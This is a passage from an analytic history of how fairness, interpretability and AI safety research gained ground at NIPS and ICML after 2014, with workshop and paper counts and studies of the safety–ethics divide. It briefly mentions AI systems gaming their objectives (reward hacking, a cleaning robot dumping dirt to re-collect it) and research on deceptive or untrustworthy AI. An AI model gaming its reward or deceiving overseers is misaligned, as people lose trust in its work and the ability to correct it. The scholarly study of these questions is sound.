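The organisers went on to good research jobs. Hardt writes in *Moritz Hardt* that he now directs a department at a Max Planck institute. Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor at MIT, according to Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Steinhardt joined the faculty at Berkeley, and Kim became a senior research scientist at Google Brain, as MLconf reports. Barocas is a principal researcher at Microsoft, according to the Simons Foundation's *Solon Barocas, Ph.D*. But the chairs accepted these people's proposals, and their subjects then became popular. The table omits any student who spent two years on a subject that never became popular, so it cannot show how risky it was to choose these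 subjects in 2014.

### An epistemic community?

Belfield offered two explanations for the AI community's successes between 2013 and 2019. He did not distinguish junior from senior people, and he counted founding new research fields as only one of several forms of activism, alongside open letters and strikes. He also worked at CSER, which had sponsored one of the workshops.

His first explanation is that AI researchers formed an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. The usual examples are nuclear physicists and climate scientists. Following the political scientist Mai'a Cross, he gives five conditions under which such a group tends to be persuasive.

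| Condition | Fairness workshops | Safety workshops |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and in the news | Yes: the White House review, then COMPAS | Yes: *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's warnings |
| The experts can reach decision-makers | Yes, through people who worked in Washington | Mainly through senior people such as Russell |
| There are respected figures, the systems are technical, and the aims suit existing institutions | Yes: error rates for each group | Only in part, because the systems people feared did not exist |
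| The experts get involved early, while the questions are still technical | Yes | Yes |
| The group is more credible and united than its opponents | United on the problem, divided on the definition of fairness | Doubtful, because well-known researchers called the worry premature |

Fairness meets the conditions better than safety does, and "Gender Shades" meets them best, because companies could check its figures and fix their products without changing their business. This may be why the fairness workshops, unlike the safety workshops, had their own conference by 2018.

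The explanation's weakness is that it starts with recognised experts. In 2014 Barocas was a postdoc from another discipline, and in 2016 Steinhardt was a student. They became recognised largely because NIPS and ICML gave them space for workshops and better-known people agreed to speak there. Workshop chairs are also much easier to persuade than governments. Belfield's conditions help explain what a group of recognised experts can achieve once it exists, but not how newcomers get into it.

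### Or bargaining power?

Belfield's second explanation treats AI researchers as workers whom employers needed to keep. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said that the best thing researchers can do is "vote with their feet". Drawing on Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, Belfield says that workers' success depends on the company's products, how bargaining is organised, how hard the workers are to replace, the supply of labour, and the workers' willingness to act together.

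Belfield judged that four of the five factors favoured AI workers. Large technology companies sell to the public and fear bad publicity. They depend on rare skills for which demand exceeded supply, although estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. AI workers were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The fifth factor, how bargaining was organised, was unfavourable because few technology workers belonged to a union.

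This explains the 2018 protests at Google well. It explains the workshops less well, because Hardt, Barocas and Steinhardt made no demands on an employer. Their scarce skills did help them indirectly, by making it safer to try something new. The renaming of NIPS fits better than the workshops do. The board changed its mind after a public protest, which it had reason to fear because the conference depends on volunteers, speakers and sponsors. Belfield cites the renaming as a sign of the community's shared culture, but the poll on the name produced no consensus, which suggests that the community was divided.

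Gebru's dismissal shows the limits of this power. She lost her job even though Google sold to the public, her skills were rare, and many of her colleagues protested. Her skills did let her continue her career, and in 2021 she founded her own research institute.

Belfield left open whether the community would stay united as it grew. Newcomers who had not all attended "the same small academic conferences" might be less cohesive, but university courses on AI ethics might make them more engaged. The workshops' organisers had attended the same small conferences.

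### Sponsors, funders, reporters and the White House

If young researchers only carried out what others had already set in motion, the credit belongs elsewhere. The dates help to test this.

Hardt and Barocas built their proposal for the first FAT/ML workshop around the White House review, which appeared on 1 May 2014, three months before NIPS workshop proposals were due. They seem to have used it to justify something they already wanted to do. Hardt had worked on fairness since 2010, and Barocas had run "Governing Algorithms" before President Obama ordered the review. The review was also not entirely independent of their circle. O'Neil wrote that David Robinson and Harlan Yu, who spoke in Montreal, had been "an important part" of it.

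ProPublica published "Machine Bias" after the first two fairness workshops, so press investigations came too late to start the series. They strongly influenced what followed by giving researchers a data set and a public dispute, and outsiders a reason to care. For safety, press coverage came first and made the subject both famous and slightly ridiculous. Steinhardt's sober calls for papers make more sense as a reaction against that coverage than as a product of it.

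Funding also explains how safety work entered the conferences better than it explains how fairness work did. The Future of Life Institute gave grants to several organisers of the first reliability workshop a year before it was held. The largest fund for work on fairness, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, began in January 2017, after FAT/ML had met three times.

Support from senior researchers is the strongest competing explanation, because it appears in nearly every case. Dwork introduced Hardt to fairness, Liang supervised Steinhardt, and Russell, Dragan and Abbeel advised Hadfield-Menell. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft gave a talk in Montreal and joined the organisers the next year, and the group she helped to lead later hired both Barocas and Gebru as postdocs. Without these senior people, younger researchers would have had fewer ideas to discuss and fewer jobs. However, Dwork had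 published "Fairness Through Awareness" in 2012 and the AAAI panel on long-term AI had met in 2009, and neither led to a workshop series at NIPS or ICML until younger people proposed one.

Credit also tends to go to senior researchers, so the juniors' share is easy to underestimate. Hadfield-Menell, a student, was the first author of "Inverse Reward Design", but CHAI's announcement (2017) names Russell and Dragan first and says they published the paper "with a number of other authors".

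## Had these topics become central by 2018?

Young organisers and their senior allies had put fairness, transparency and safety on the programme. But machine learning was growing so fast that almost every subject at NIPS had more papers and a bigger audience in 2018 than in 2014. Krakovna wrote after the 2017 conference that near-term safety was "now mainstream", based on what she had seen and heard there, but counts suggest that these topics were less central than that.

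A subject can be central because many people work on it, as with optimisation in machine learning, or because even researchers who work on other things have to pay attention to it. The number of workshops and papers indicates how many people worked on these subjects, while keynotes, prizes and rules for authors are better evidence of whether other researchers had to pay attention to them.

### How fast was NIPS growing?

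| Year | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,420 | 360 | About 2,000 |
| 2014 | 1,678 | 414 | About 2,500 |
| 2015 | 1,838 | 403 | About 3,700 |
| 2016 | About 2,400 | 568 | Over 5,000 |
| 2017 | 3,240 | 678 | Over 8,000 |
| 2018 | 4,854 | 1,010 | 8,300 registered |

The paper counts for 2014 come from NeurIPS's workshop book. The attendance figures are rougher, because sources disagree by several hundred people in some years. The 2018 figure is the number registered, and some counts of attendance that year are above 8,600.

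Attendance barely rose in 2018 because the organisers ran out of places. Tickets for the main conference sold out in less than twelve minutes. Submissions had no limit and rose by 50% in a year, so they are a better measure of how fast the field was growing.

A topic's share of the conference's papers rises only if the topic grows faster than the conference. To keep its share in 2018, a topic needed 30 submissions if it had 20 in 2017, or 68 if it had 20 in 2013. Interest in a topic could therefore have tripled between 2013 and 2018, and its share would still have fallen.

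### Workshops and symposia

Workshops need a different comparison, because the number of rooms limits them. NIPS had 37 workshops in 2014 and 39 in 2018, so the workshop chairs had about the same number of places to give out, even though the field had grown much larger.

The table below counts a workshop or symposium if its title or official description makes one of three things its main subject:

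- the fairness, ethics or law of automated decisions
- whether people can understand or inspect a model
- whether a system will behave as its designers intend, especially in new conditions

The count leaves out competitions and workshops on privacy, on security against attackers and on using machine learning for good causes. It also leaves out workshops that mention fairness or interpretability only in a list of topics. A two-day workshop counts once.

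| Year | NIPS sessions that qualify | All NIPS workshops and symposia | ICML workshops that qualify | All ICML workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1: FAT/ML | 37 | None known | – |
| 2015 | 1: "Algorithms Among Us" (symposium) | 41 | 1: FAT/ML | – |
| 2016 | 3: "Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems"; "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild"; "Machine Learning and the Law" (symposium) | 53 | 2: WHI; "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" | – |
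| 2017 | At least 4: "Aligned Artificial Intelligence"; two workshops on interpretable models; "Interpretable Machine Learning" (symposium) | About 55 | 2: WHI; "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" | 22 |
| 2018 | 3: ethical, social and governance issues; AI in financial services; interpretability and robustness in audio, speech and language | 39 | 5: FAT/ML; WHI; two more on explainable systems; deep learning in safety-critical engineering | 68, shared with two other conferences |

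The totals come from the conferences' own programmes. NIPS (2015) announced 38 workshops and three symposia. The workshop book from NIPS (2016) lists 50 workshops, and the one from NIPS (2018) lists 39. The NIPS total for 2017 is approximate, and a dash marks a year without a reliable total. In 2018 ICML held its workshops jointly with IJCAI and with AAMAS, a conference on software agents. IJCAI's list has 65 entries, one of which groups four workshops, so the 2018 share is not comparable with ICML's share for 2017.

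At NIPS the three topics went from one session in 37 (2.7%) to three in 39 (7.7%) in 2018. Their share nearly tripled, even though a new subject could usually get a room only if another went without. But the numbers are very small. If two of the 2018 sessions had covered these topics instead of three, the share would have been 5.1%.

The result also depends somewhat on the counting rule. A looser rule, which adds workshops on robustness, security and privacy, gives two sessions out of 37 in 2014 (5%) and five out of 39 in 2018 (13%). The share more than doubled under either rule. Four workshops at NIPS in 2018 had "reinforcement" in their titles, more than the total for fairness, transparency and safety under the stricter rule.

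Not every topic rose steadily. FAT/ML met at NIPS only in 2014, and fairness had no workshop of its own there in the next three years. Fairness returned in 2018 as part of a broader workshop on ethical, social and governance issues. The organisers included Ed Felten, who had spoken in Montreal about cryptography, and Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the impossibility results. According to NeurIPS's abstracts of the 2018 workshops, the organisers asked how fairness measures relate to one another and whether moral philosophy could help people choose between them. The workshop on financial services dealt with lenders' need to show regulators that their models are unbiased.

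Interpretability did better, with at least one session at NIPS and the WHI workshop at ICML every year from 2016. By 2018, researchers in speech and language were also running their own sessions on it.

Safety workshops peaked in 2016 and 2017, when both conferences held one each year. NIPS held none in 2018. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped to run all four earlier workshops, instead helped to organise that year's NIPS workshop on security in machine learning. He had worked on a similar workshop in 2017, which NIPS listed alongside "Aligned Artificial Intelligence". The only workshop in Stockholm that counts under safety was about engineering, such as the control of machinery. A half-day workshop on how to specify goals for reinforcement learning was closer to the concerns of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and might be counted under a looser definition.

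Counting workshops by title also misses some of the work. It leaves out the workshop on general debates in machine learning where Ben Green and Lily Hu presented their criticism of fairness research. A fall in the number of workshops can even be a good sign, if researchers no longer need them because the main track accepts their papers.

### Did the papers reach the main track?

Prates and colleagues tried to answer a similar question for ethics in general, using a sample that included 6,509 papers from NIPS and 3,568 from ICML. Because a raw count means little, they compared ethics words in titles with "classical" words such as "planning" and "reasoning" and "trending" words such as "deep learning". At the main AI conferences, the trending words rose sharply in the early 2010s, but the ethics words had no comparable rise. Interest in ethics seemed to be growing at AAAI and IJCAI, but they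 called the data for NIPS and ICML "not conclusive". They could also search abstracts for AAAI and NIPS, where ethics words peaked at about ten matches per thousand papers at AAAI and about four per thousand at NIPS.

Their list of 28 words omits the main terms for fairness, transparency and safety, so it would miss even well-known papers. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published at NIPS in 2016, shows how to adjust a trained classifier so that qualified people in every group have the same chance of a favourable decision. It became one of the most cited papers on fairness, but its title contains none of the 28 words. The list would also have missed "Inverse Reward Design".

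Adding the missing words would produce false matches. "Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games", which won a prize at NIPS in 2017, is about games such as poker, and "safe" means that an opponent cannot exploit the strategy. Prates and colleagues had already dropped "control" and "social" from their list because most of the matches had nothing to do with ethics, and they removed other false matches by hand.

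Prates and colleagues also grouped most of their results into five-year periods, which are too long to show a change between 2014 and 2018. They found that when an ethics word appears in an abstract, it appears in the title only 11.5% of the time. If so, a search of abstracts should have produced several times as many matches as a search of titles, yet they reported almost no difference. They may have adjusted for length, but they do not explain the discrepancy. Their study seems inconclusive, and it is not evidence that NIPS ignored these subjects.

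*Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, counts NeurIPS papers by topic from 2015 to 2022, with separate counts for the main track and the workshops. Dividing a topic's main-track count by the number of accepted papers gives its share.

| Main-track papers | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 568 | 678 | 1,010 | About 2,670 |
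| Fairness and bias | At most 4 (0.7%) | 10 (1.5%) | 16 (1.6%) | 71 (2.7%) |
| Interpretability | 6 (1.1%) | 5 (0.7%) | 7 (0.7%) | 24 (0.9%) |
| Privacy | 2 (0.4%) | 2 (0.3%) | 7 (0.7%) | 27 (1.0%) |

Fairness papers clearly grew as a share of the main track between 2016 and 2018. Their number at least quadrupled, while the track grew by 78%. Most of the gain in share came in 2017. The share rose only slightly in 2018, and would have fallen with two fewer papers. Fairness rose again in 2019, to 36 papers, or about 2.5% of the main track.

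Interpretability had six papers in 2016 and seven in 2018, so its share fell by about a third, even though the subject gained a tutorial, a symposium with thousands of listeners and a Pentagon programme in those two years. In 2022 its share was still slightly below the 2016 level.

That result is surprising, and there is reason to doubt the counts. Ngo found six papers on interpretability at NIPS in 2016, apparently all in the main track. But a workshop on the subject met in Barcelona that December, and NIPS lists talks there by the winners of the workshop's best-paper awards. One of the winning papers was by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who later developed the explanation method SHAP. So Ngo's method missed a good deal of relevant work. If it missed about the same proportion every year, the flat trend would still be right, but with numbers this small, a few missed papers could hide a rise.

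The number of fairness papers at workshops rose more sharply, from 24 in 2017 to 109 in 2018, far more than the growth of the conference can explain. Two workshops would rarely hold so many papers, so Ngo probably included some from related workshops such as "AI for Social Good".

Ngo suggests that as a topic becomes mainstream, its papers often move from small workshops to the main track or a specialised conference. Privacy fits this pattern well, since the main track's share of NeurIPS privacy papers rose from 9% in 2018 to 26% in 2022. Fairness fits less well. The main track's share of fairness papers rose from 13% in 2018 to 32% in 2019, but fell to 19% by 2022 because the number of workshop papers grew even faster than the number of main-track papers.

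They were also going to FAccT, although Ngo's figures for that conference need correcting. Ngo writes that accepted submissions rose from 71 in 2018 to 772 in 2022, but the first FAT* conference had 17 papers. Ngo's chart sorts the submissions by affiliation (universities, companies, governments and so on), so it probably counts authors or their employers instead of papers. Ngo's figures work out to 4.2 per paper for 2018 (71 divided by 17) and 3.5 per paper for 2018 to 2021 (783 divided by the 224 papers that Laufer and colleagues counted), which are both believable numbers of authors.

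The tenfold growth may still be roughly right, even if the unit is wrong. NeurIPS submissions only about doubled in the same four years, so FAccT grew much faster, though from a very small start. But having its own busy conference does not make a topic central to NIPS or ICML, and may make it less central there if authors send their best work to the new conference instead.

### Keynotes, tutorials and prizes

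These topics gained prestige before they accounted for many papers. At NIPS in December 2017, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt gave one of the nine tutorials, on fairness in machine learning, which put the subject beside established ones such as Gaussian processes and optimal transport. But tutorials ran in parallel, so attendees could choose others. For example, *NIPS 2017 Notes* (Abel, 2017) covers two tutorials from that Monday, on Gaussian processes and on reverse-engineering intelligence.

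Attendees were more likely to see the keynote that Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now, gave that week, "The Trouble with Bias". She argued that researchers had concentrated on harms of allocation, in which a system denies someone a loan or a job. They had paid less attention to harms of representation, in which a system demeans a group even if nobody loses anything measurable. One of her examples was Google's photo program, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Comparing error rates in lending or hiring would not capture that harm. Ngo used her distinction six years later to define algorithmic bias.

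An invitation to give a keynote is weak evidence that a subject is central. Organisers often choose speakers because they will talk about something the audience does not know. Abel records that another keynote at the same conference, by John Platt of Google, was about the next hundred years of civilisation and research into zero-carbon energy. Nobody took that keynote as a sign that energy had become central to machine learning.

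Prizes are better evidence, because a committee has to choose the winner over papers on every other subject. Two papers shared ICML's best-paper award in July 2018, and one was about fairness. In "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", Lydia Liu, Hardt and three colleagues at Berkeley asked whether rules that make lending fairer help the people they are supposed to protect.

Suppose that borrowers who repay a loan gain 75 points on their credit score, and those who default lose 150. If a borrower repays with probability *p*, a loan changes the score on average by

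75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150,

which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default. Its average profit is *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4, so it makes money only if *p* is above 0.8. Left to itself, the bank will turn down people between two-thirds and 0.8, whom a loan would help on average.

Now a regulator requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group, so the bank must lower its threshold for a group with lower scores. This helps the group as long as the added borrowers have *p* between two-thirds and 0.8. But if the bank has to accept applicants with *p* = 0.5, they will lose an average of 37.5 points each, and the group may end up with worse credit than without the rule. Liu and her colleagues showed that a fairness rule can help or harm a group depending on how borrowers'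 lives change after the decision, which the formulas from the COMPAS dispute leave out.

The other winner was about security. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a program go wrong. Seven of the defences worked mainly by hiding the information an attacker would normally use to find such inputs. The researchers defeated six of these seven completely and one in part. If robustness counts as AI safety, this prize also went to safety work, although the paper does not discuss advanced AI.

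One of the three runners-up was also about fairness. Tatsunori Hashimoto, Percy Liang and two colleagues studied what happens when a program serves a minority group badly and some of the group's members stop using it. The program then has less data about the group and serves it worse, so more members leave. A program that looks fair at first can become unfair this way without anyone changing the algorithm.

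Two of the five papers that ICML honoured were about fairness. If fairness had about the same share of papers there as at NIPS, around 1.6%, one would expect it to win a prize in about one year out of twelve. The result may reflect the tastes of a small committee, or chance. None of the four best papers at NeurIPS that December was on fairness, interpretability or safety.

### Rules that applied to everyone

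Conference organisers use a list of subject areas to match papers with reviewers, so without a suitable category, a paper on fairness might go to a specialist in optimisation. By 2019 at the latest, authors at NeurIPS could choose "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" as a subject area, but only as a branch of applications. The 2020 call for papers grouped fairness, interpretability, privacy and AI safety under the social aspects of machine learning, which gave safety an official recognition it had lacked in 2018.

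Also in 2020, NeurIPS began to require every author, even those proving results about optimisation, to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering its ethical aspects and its consequences for society. Ngo takes the requirement as a sign that the community considered ethics important at an early stage of research. It is the clearest case of a rule that made everyone pay attention to these topics, but it came two years after 2018.

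The requirement to write a statement also suggests that most authors were not already discussing the possible harms of their work. Authors could write a paragraph about possible misuse without doing research on it, and many had no training in the subject. The next year the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which asked authors whether they had discussed possible harms, along with many questions about their methods.

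### A different answer for each topic

Of these topics, fairness came closest to being central. By the end of 2018 it had a tutorial, a keynote, a shared best-paper award and a conference of its own, and its share of the NIPS main track had at least doubled in two years. A doctoral student could build a career on it, which was doubtful in 2014. Fairness was established but not central, since more than 98% of main-track papers were about something else. According to NeurIPS, the organisers of the optimisation workshop described their subject in 2017 as the second largest at NIPS.

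Interpretability, one part of transparency, had been in the proceedings since 1991 and drew large audiences by 2017, but far fewer people published on it, and its share of the main track seems to have stayed flat. The other part, openness about how companies and courts use their systems, was hardly discussed at NIPS or ICML apart from a few sessions on law and ethics. People who studied it went to FAT*.

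Safety is the hardest of these topics to measure because the count depends on the definition. If it includes adversarial examples and other failures of robustness, safety was already a large subject in 2018, and much of the growth came from people who did not think of themselves as safety researchers. In the narrower sense used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who wanted agents that share the objectives of the people they affect, it was still marginal. The four papers that Krakovna picked out in 2017 were 0.6% of the main track, and even if she missed another four, the share would be little more than 1%. Ngo's chapter has counts for fairness, interpretability, privacy, causal reasoning and applications such as health care, but none for safety. Krakovna was right that long-term safety was only "slowly going mainstream". She and several colleagues held a workshop on it, called "Safe Machine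 Learning", at ICLR in May 2019.

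## Did fairness and safety researchers form one community?

Krakovna counted fairness as near-term safety. But the fairness and safety workshops had few organisers, speakers or sponsors in common, so fairness researchers probably did not think of their work that way.

### Who took part in both?

Eleven people organised the four safety workshops of 2016 and 2017. None of them was among the seven who ran FAT/ML in Lille, and only one, Adrian Weller, is among the 65 people FAccT lists as chairs or programme committee members of the first FAT* conference.

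Weller did more than anyone else to connect fairness and safety researchers. He helped to run three of the safety workshops, two interpretability workshops and two NIPS symposia on AI and society, and studied fairness with Krishna Gummadi's group at a Max Planck institute. Two of their papers appear in MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*. In one, presented at both NIPS and FAT/ML in 2017, they called a program fair if no group would prefer the decisions it would get under another group's rules. In the other, they asked people which facts about a person a program may fairly use. That paper won an award at "Machine Learning and the Law", a 2016 symposium in Barcelona. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sponsored both that symposium and Steinhardt's reliability workshop the next day. FAT* had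 other backers, mainly technology companies and foundations interested in current policy.

At least three more of the eleven later worked on fairness. Percy Liang co-wrote the 2018 ICML paper on minority users who abandon a program that serves them badly. Anca Dragan had spoken on *Learning Reliable Objectives* at the Barcelona workshop. She and Smitha Milli later wrote "The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" with Moritz Hardt and John Miller for FAT* in 2019.

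Milli and her colleagues took up a problem that both groups had raised. In 2014 Hardt and Barocas had asked whether a classifier stays accurate once people know which signals it uses. Two years later, Steinhardt asked what to do about users who "might also behave strategically". Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of 600 or more, and applicants learn how to add 50 points without becoming any more likely to repay. The lender can protect itself by raising the threshold to 650. But an honest applicant with 620 points, who would have repaid, must now raise their score the same way to get a loan. Milli and her colleagues proved that this kind of protection always puts a greater burden on people who deserve approval, and showed that disadvantaged groups can bear more of it. The stricter program might therefore seem robust to a safety researcher but unjust to a fairness researcher.

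The safety organisers did not seek out fairness researchers. Their abstracts for the workshops at NeurIPS 2016 and ICML 2017 listed the fields they hoped to draw on. The second added game theory and cognitive science, but neither included fairness. Steinhardt's Barcelona call did ask how a system could reflect "the values of the humans who use it", but FAT/ML was more concerned with people who do not use the system, such as a defendant whom a judge assesses with COMPAS.

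Interpretability researchers mixed more easily with both groups. Been Kim chaired a track at the first FAT*, and Zachary Lipton and Sameer Singh, a co-inventor of LIME, sat on its programme committee. Liang and Hanna Wallach both spoke at Kim's workshop in 2016.

### Two attempts to bring them together

Krakovna and seven colleagues held "Safe Machine Learning" at ICLR in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* (2019) lists Weller among the organisers, as well as Silvia Chiappa, who worked on fairness at DeepMind. They wanted to bring together people who worked on near-term and long-term safety, and divided the subject into three parts:

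- specification, or defining what a system is for
- robustness, or making it withstand unexpected conditions
- assurance, or monitoring and controlling it

ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* placed fairness under specification, alongside reward hacking and side effects. Its abstract included the question of how to prevent historical prejudices and stereotypes in the data from carrying over into the finished system.

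It makes some sense to treat unfairness as a safety problem. Suppose an employer wants a program that finds good workers but trains it to copy past hiring decisions. The program will learn the old prejudices because the designer gave it the wrong goal, much as the designer of the textbook robot did by rewarding it for collecting dirt, which led it to dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. The comparison doesn't hold if the program does exactly what the employer wants and this harms applicants. It also doesn't help settle disagreements about what a fair result would be, such as the one over COMPAS.

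About 100 people attended the Safe ML workshop at ICLR, according to Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were on adversarial examples, five on long-term safety and only two on fairness. None of the six talks was mainly about fairness. Panellists agreed that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also saw a link between adversarial examples and long-term safety, as Goodfellow had in 2017, but there was a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones. The panel on priorities wanted social scientists to have more say in how researchers define fairness. The workshop brought together researchers working on near-term and long-term problems, but most of those working on near-term problems studied attacks on classifiers.

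The second attempt, Minding the Gap, took place at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 13 December 2019. Its organisers were closer to fairness and social science. They thought that researchers in fairness, ethics and safety misunderstood one another because they used the same words for different things. They hoped to get past each group's "toy" problems, including risk scores for fairness and, for safety, the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that does terrible damage because its only goal is to make paperclips.

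Yoshua Bengio gave the opening talk. The panellists included Joshua Kroll of FAT/ML, Kim, Lily Hu, and Fabian Rogers, a Brooklyn tenant who had fought his landlord's plan to install face recognition. The programme included no organisers of the reliability workshops, of "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" or of "Safe Machine Learning". Fairness had been one of twelve topics in New Orleans, and now people in Vancouver were discussing safety largely without the researchers who worked on it. The workshop's full title at NeurIPS, *Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics*, did not mention safety. Its website gives the schedule but no conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

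### Which harms should come first?

The disagreement became much more public in 2023, after ChatGPT made advanced AI a political subject. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote two well-known people who put the risks of advanced AI first. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton called the possibility that machines will outsmart and replace people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

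Tegmark's statement is true, but what researchers should do also depends on how likely extinction is, how much their work can reduce the risk, and whether that work takes anything away from people AI harms now.

Silva and Oduro object to how safety researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe. They argue that racism against Black people, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, is catastrophic by any reasonable standard. Yet when an AI system contributes to it in hospitals or hiring, they say, safety researchers call the result bias and leave it to someone else. They say the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". They also draw on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the safety movement's ideas about intelligence back to eugenics. If that history is correct, it is a reason to examine how safety researchers set priorities, but it is not evidence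 about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identify a complaint on each side. Ethics researchers say that speculative risks draw money and attention away from people who are already suffering. Safety researchers say that an engineer cannot build a demand for "justice" into a model without a more precise definition. Roytburg and Miller mention broad support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models as a sign of common ground. This is a poor example, because Gebru and others who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" publicly criticised the letter for dwelling on hypothetical risks.

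The first complaint is a factual claim, so researchers can test it. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in which 10,800 people read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but funders and governments may behave differently because their budgets are limited.

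In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Cambridge centres CFI and CSER, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. They reasoned that future systems may grow out of present ones, so methods for understanding today's systems, and government rules for them, could help with both near-term and long-term problems.

At AIES in 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: whether the research is about existing or more advanced AI, whether the effects are immediate or long-lasting, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. For example, a government might use face recognition to suppress all opposition. The technology exists and its use for surveillance is well documented, but the effects could be extreme and last for generations, so a researcher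 who studies it belongs in neither camp. These distinctions help when researchers misunderstand each other, but they help less when researchers are competing for the same grant.

### How far apart are they now?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for problems the two fields share. They compared 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers collected from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

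Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that appear in both safety and ethics research, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and distribution shift. Researchers in the two fields often have different aims when they study the same topic. When data changes, safety researchers mostly ask whether a model is still accurate, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. Ethics researchers want explanations that a person can act on after a refusal, while safety researchers more often want to inspect and control the model's internal workings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore recommend joint work on particular problems, without requiring either side to adopt the other's philosophy.

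They also used a language model to measure how similar the abstracts are in meaning. The two sets have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making all abstracts sound the same.

Silva and Oduro used a larger and more uniform sample, the 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, a second model re-sorted a subset, and one of the researchers judged the cases where the models disagreed.

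| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 318 (4.6%) |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences | 97% | 66% |
| Used automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Used data from human participants | 1% | 10% |
| Mentioned harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period. So safety does not seem to have crowded ethics out of the conferences, though it may have done so in politics or philanthropy.

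The last row of the table exaggerates the contrast. Silva and Oduro did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk, such as human extinction. They also classified most studies of social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. They acknowledge that this partly explains why only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities.

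The wording of the 254 papers that focus on race is better evidence, because it does not depend on how the papers were sorted. Only three describe the harm in terms of safety. Several of the others report that filters meant to block toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly. Although a safety measure caused the harm in those cases, the researchers presented it as a question of ethics.

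Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, while 761 were about interpretability. Many safety researchers publish on their employers' websites, which Silva and Oduro did not search, but most of the safety research that reaches the conferences is not about the scenarios that Tegmark and his critics argued over in 2023.

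Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Going by their other percentages, random pairing would have given about 51%, so collaborations between the two fields were about a third as common as expected by chance.

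Part of that gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label. A "pure" safety author cannot have written a paper with a "pure" ethics author, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them "mixed". Collaborations between the sides must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned to one side or the other. Mixed authors make up 51% of the map, which suggests that the two communities were not closed, but the label is easy to earn because "explainability" counts as a safety keyword and "transparency" as an ethics one.

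They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration is a feature of the whole network rather than of safety and ethics in particular. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students who mapped 200 safety papers, found that a small group of people with several affiliations holds safety research itself together.

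The figures for longer chains of co-authors are more surprising, because by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

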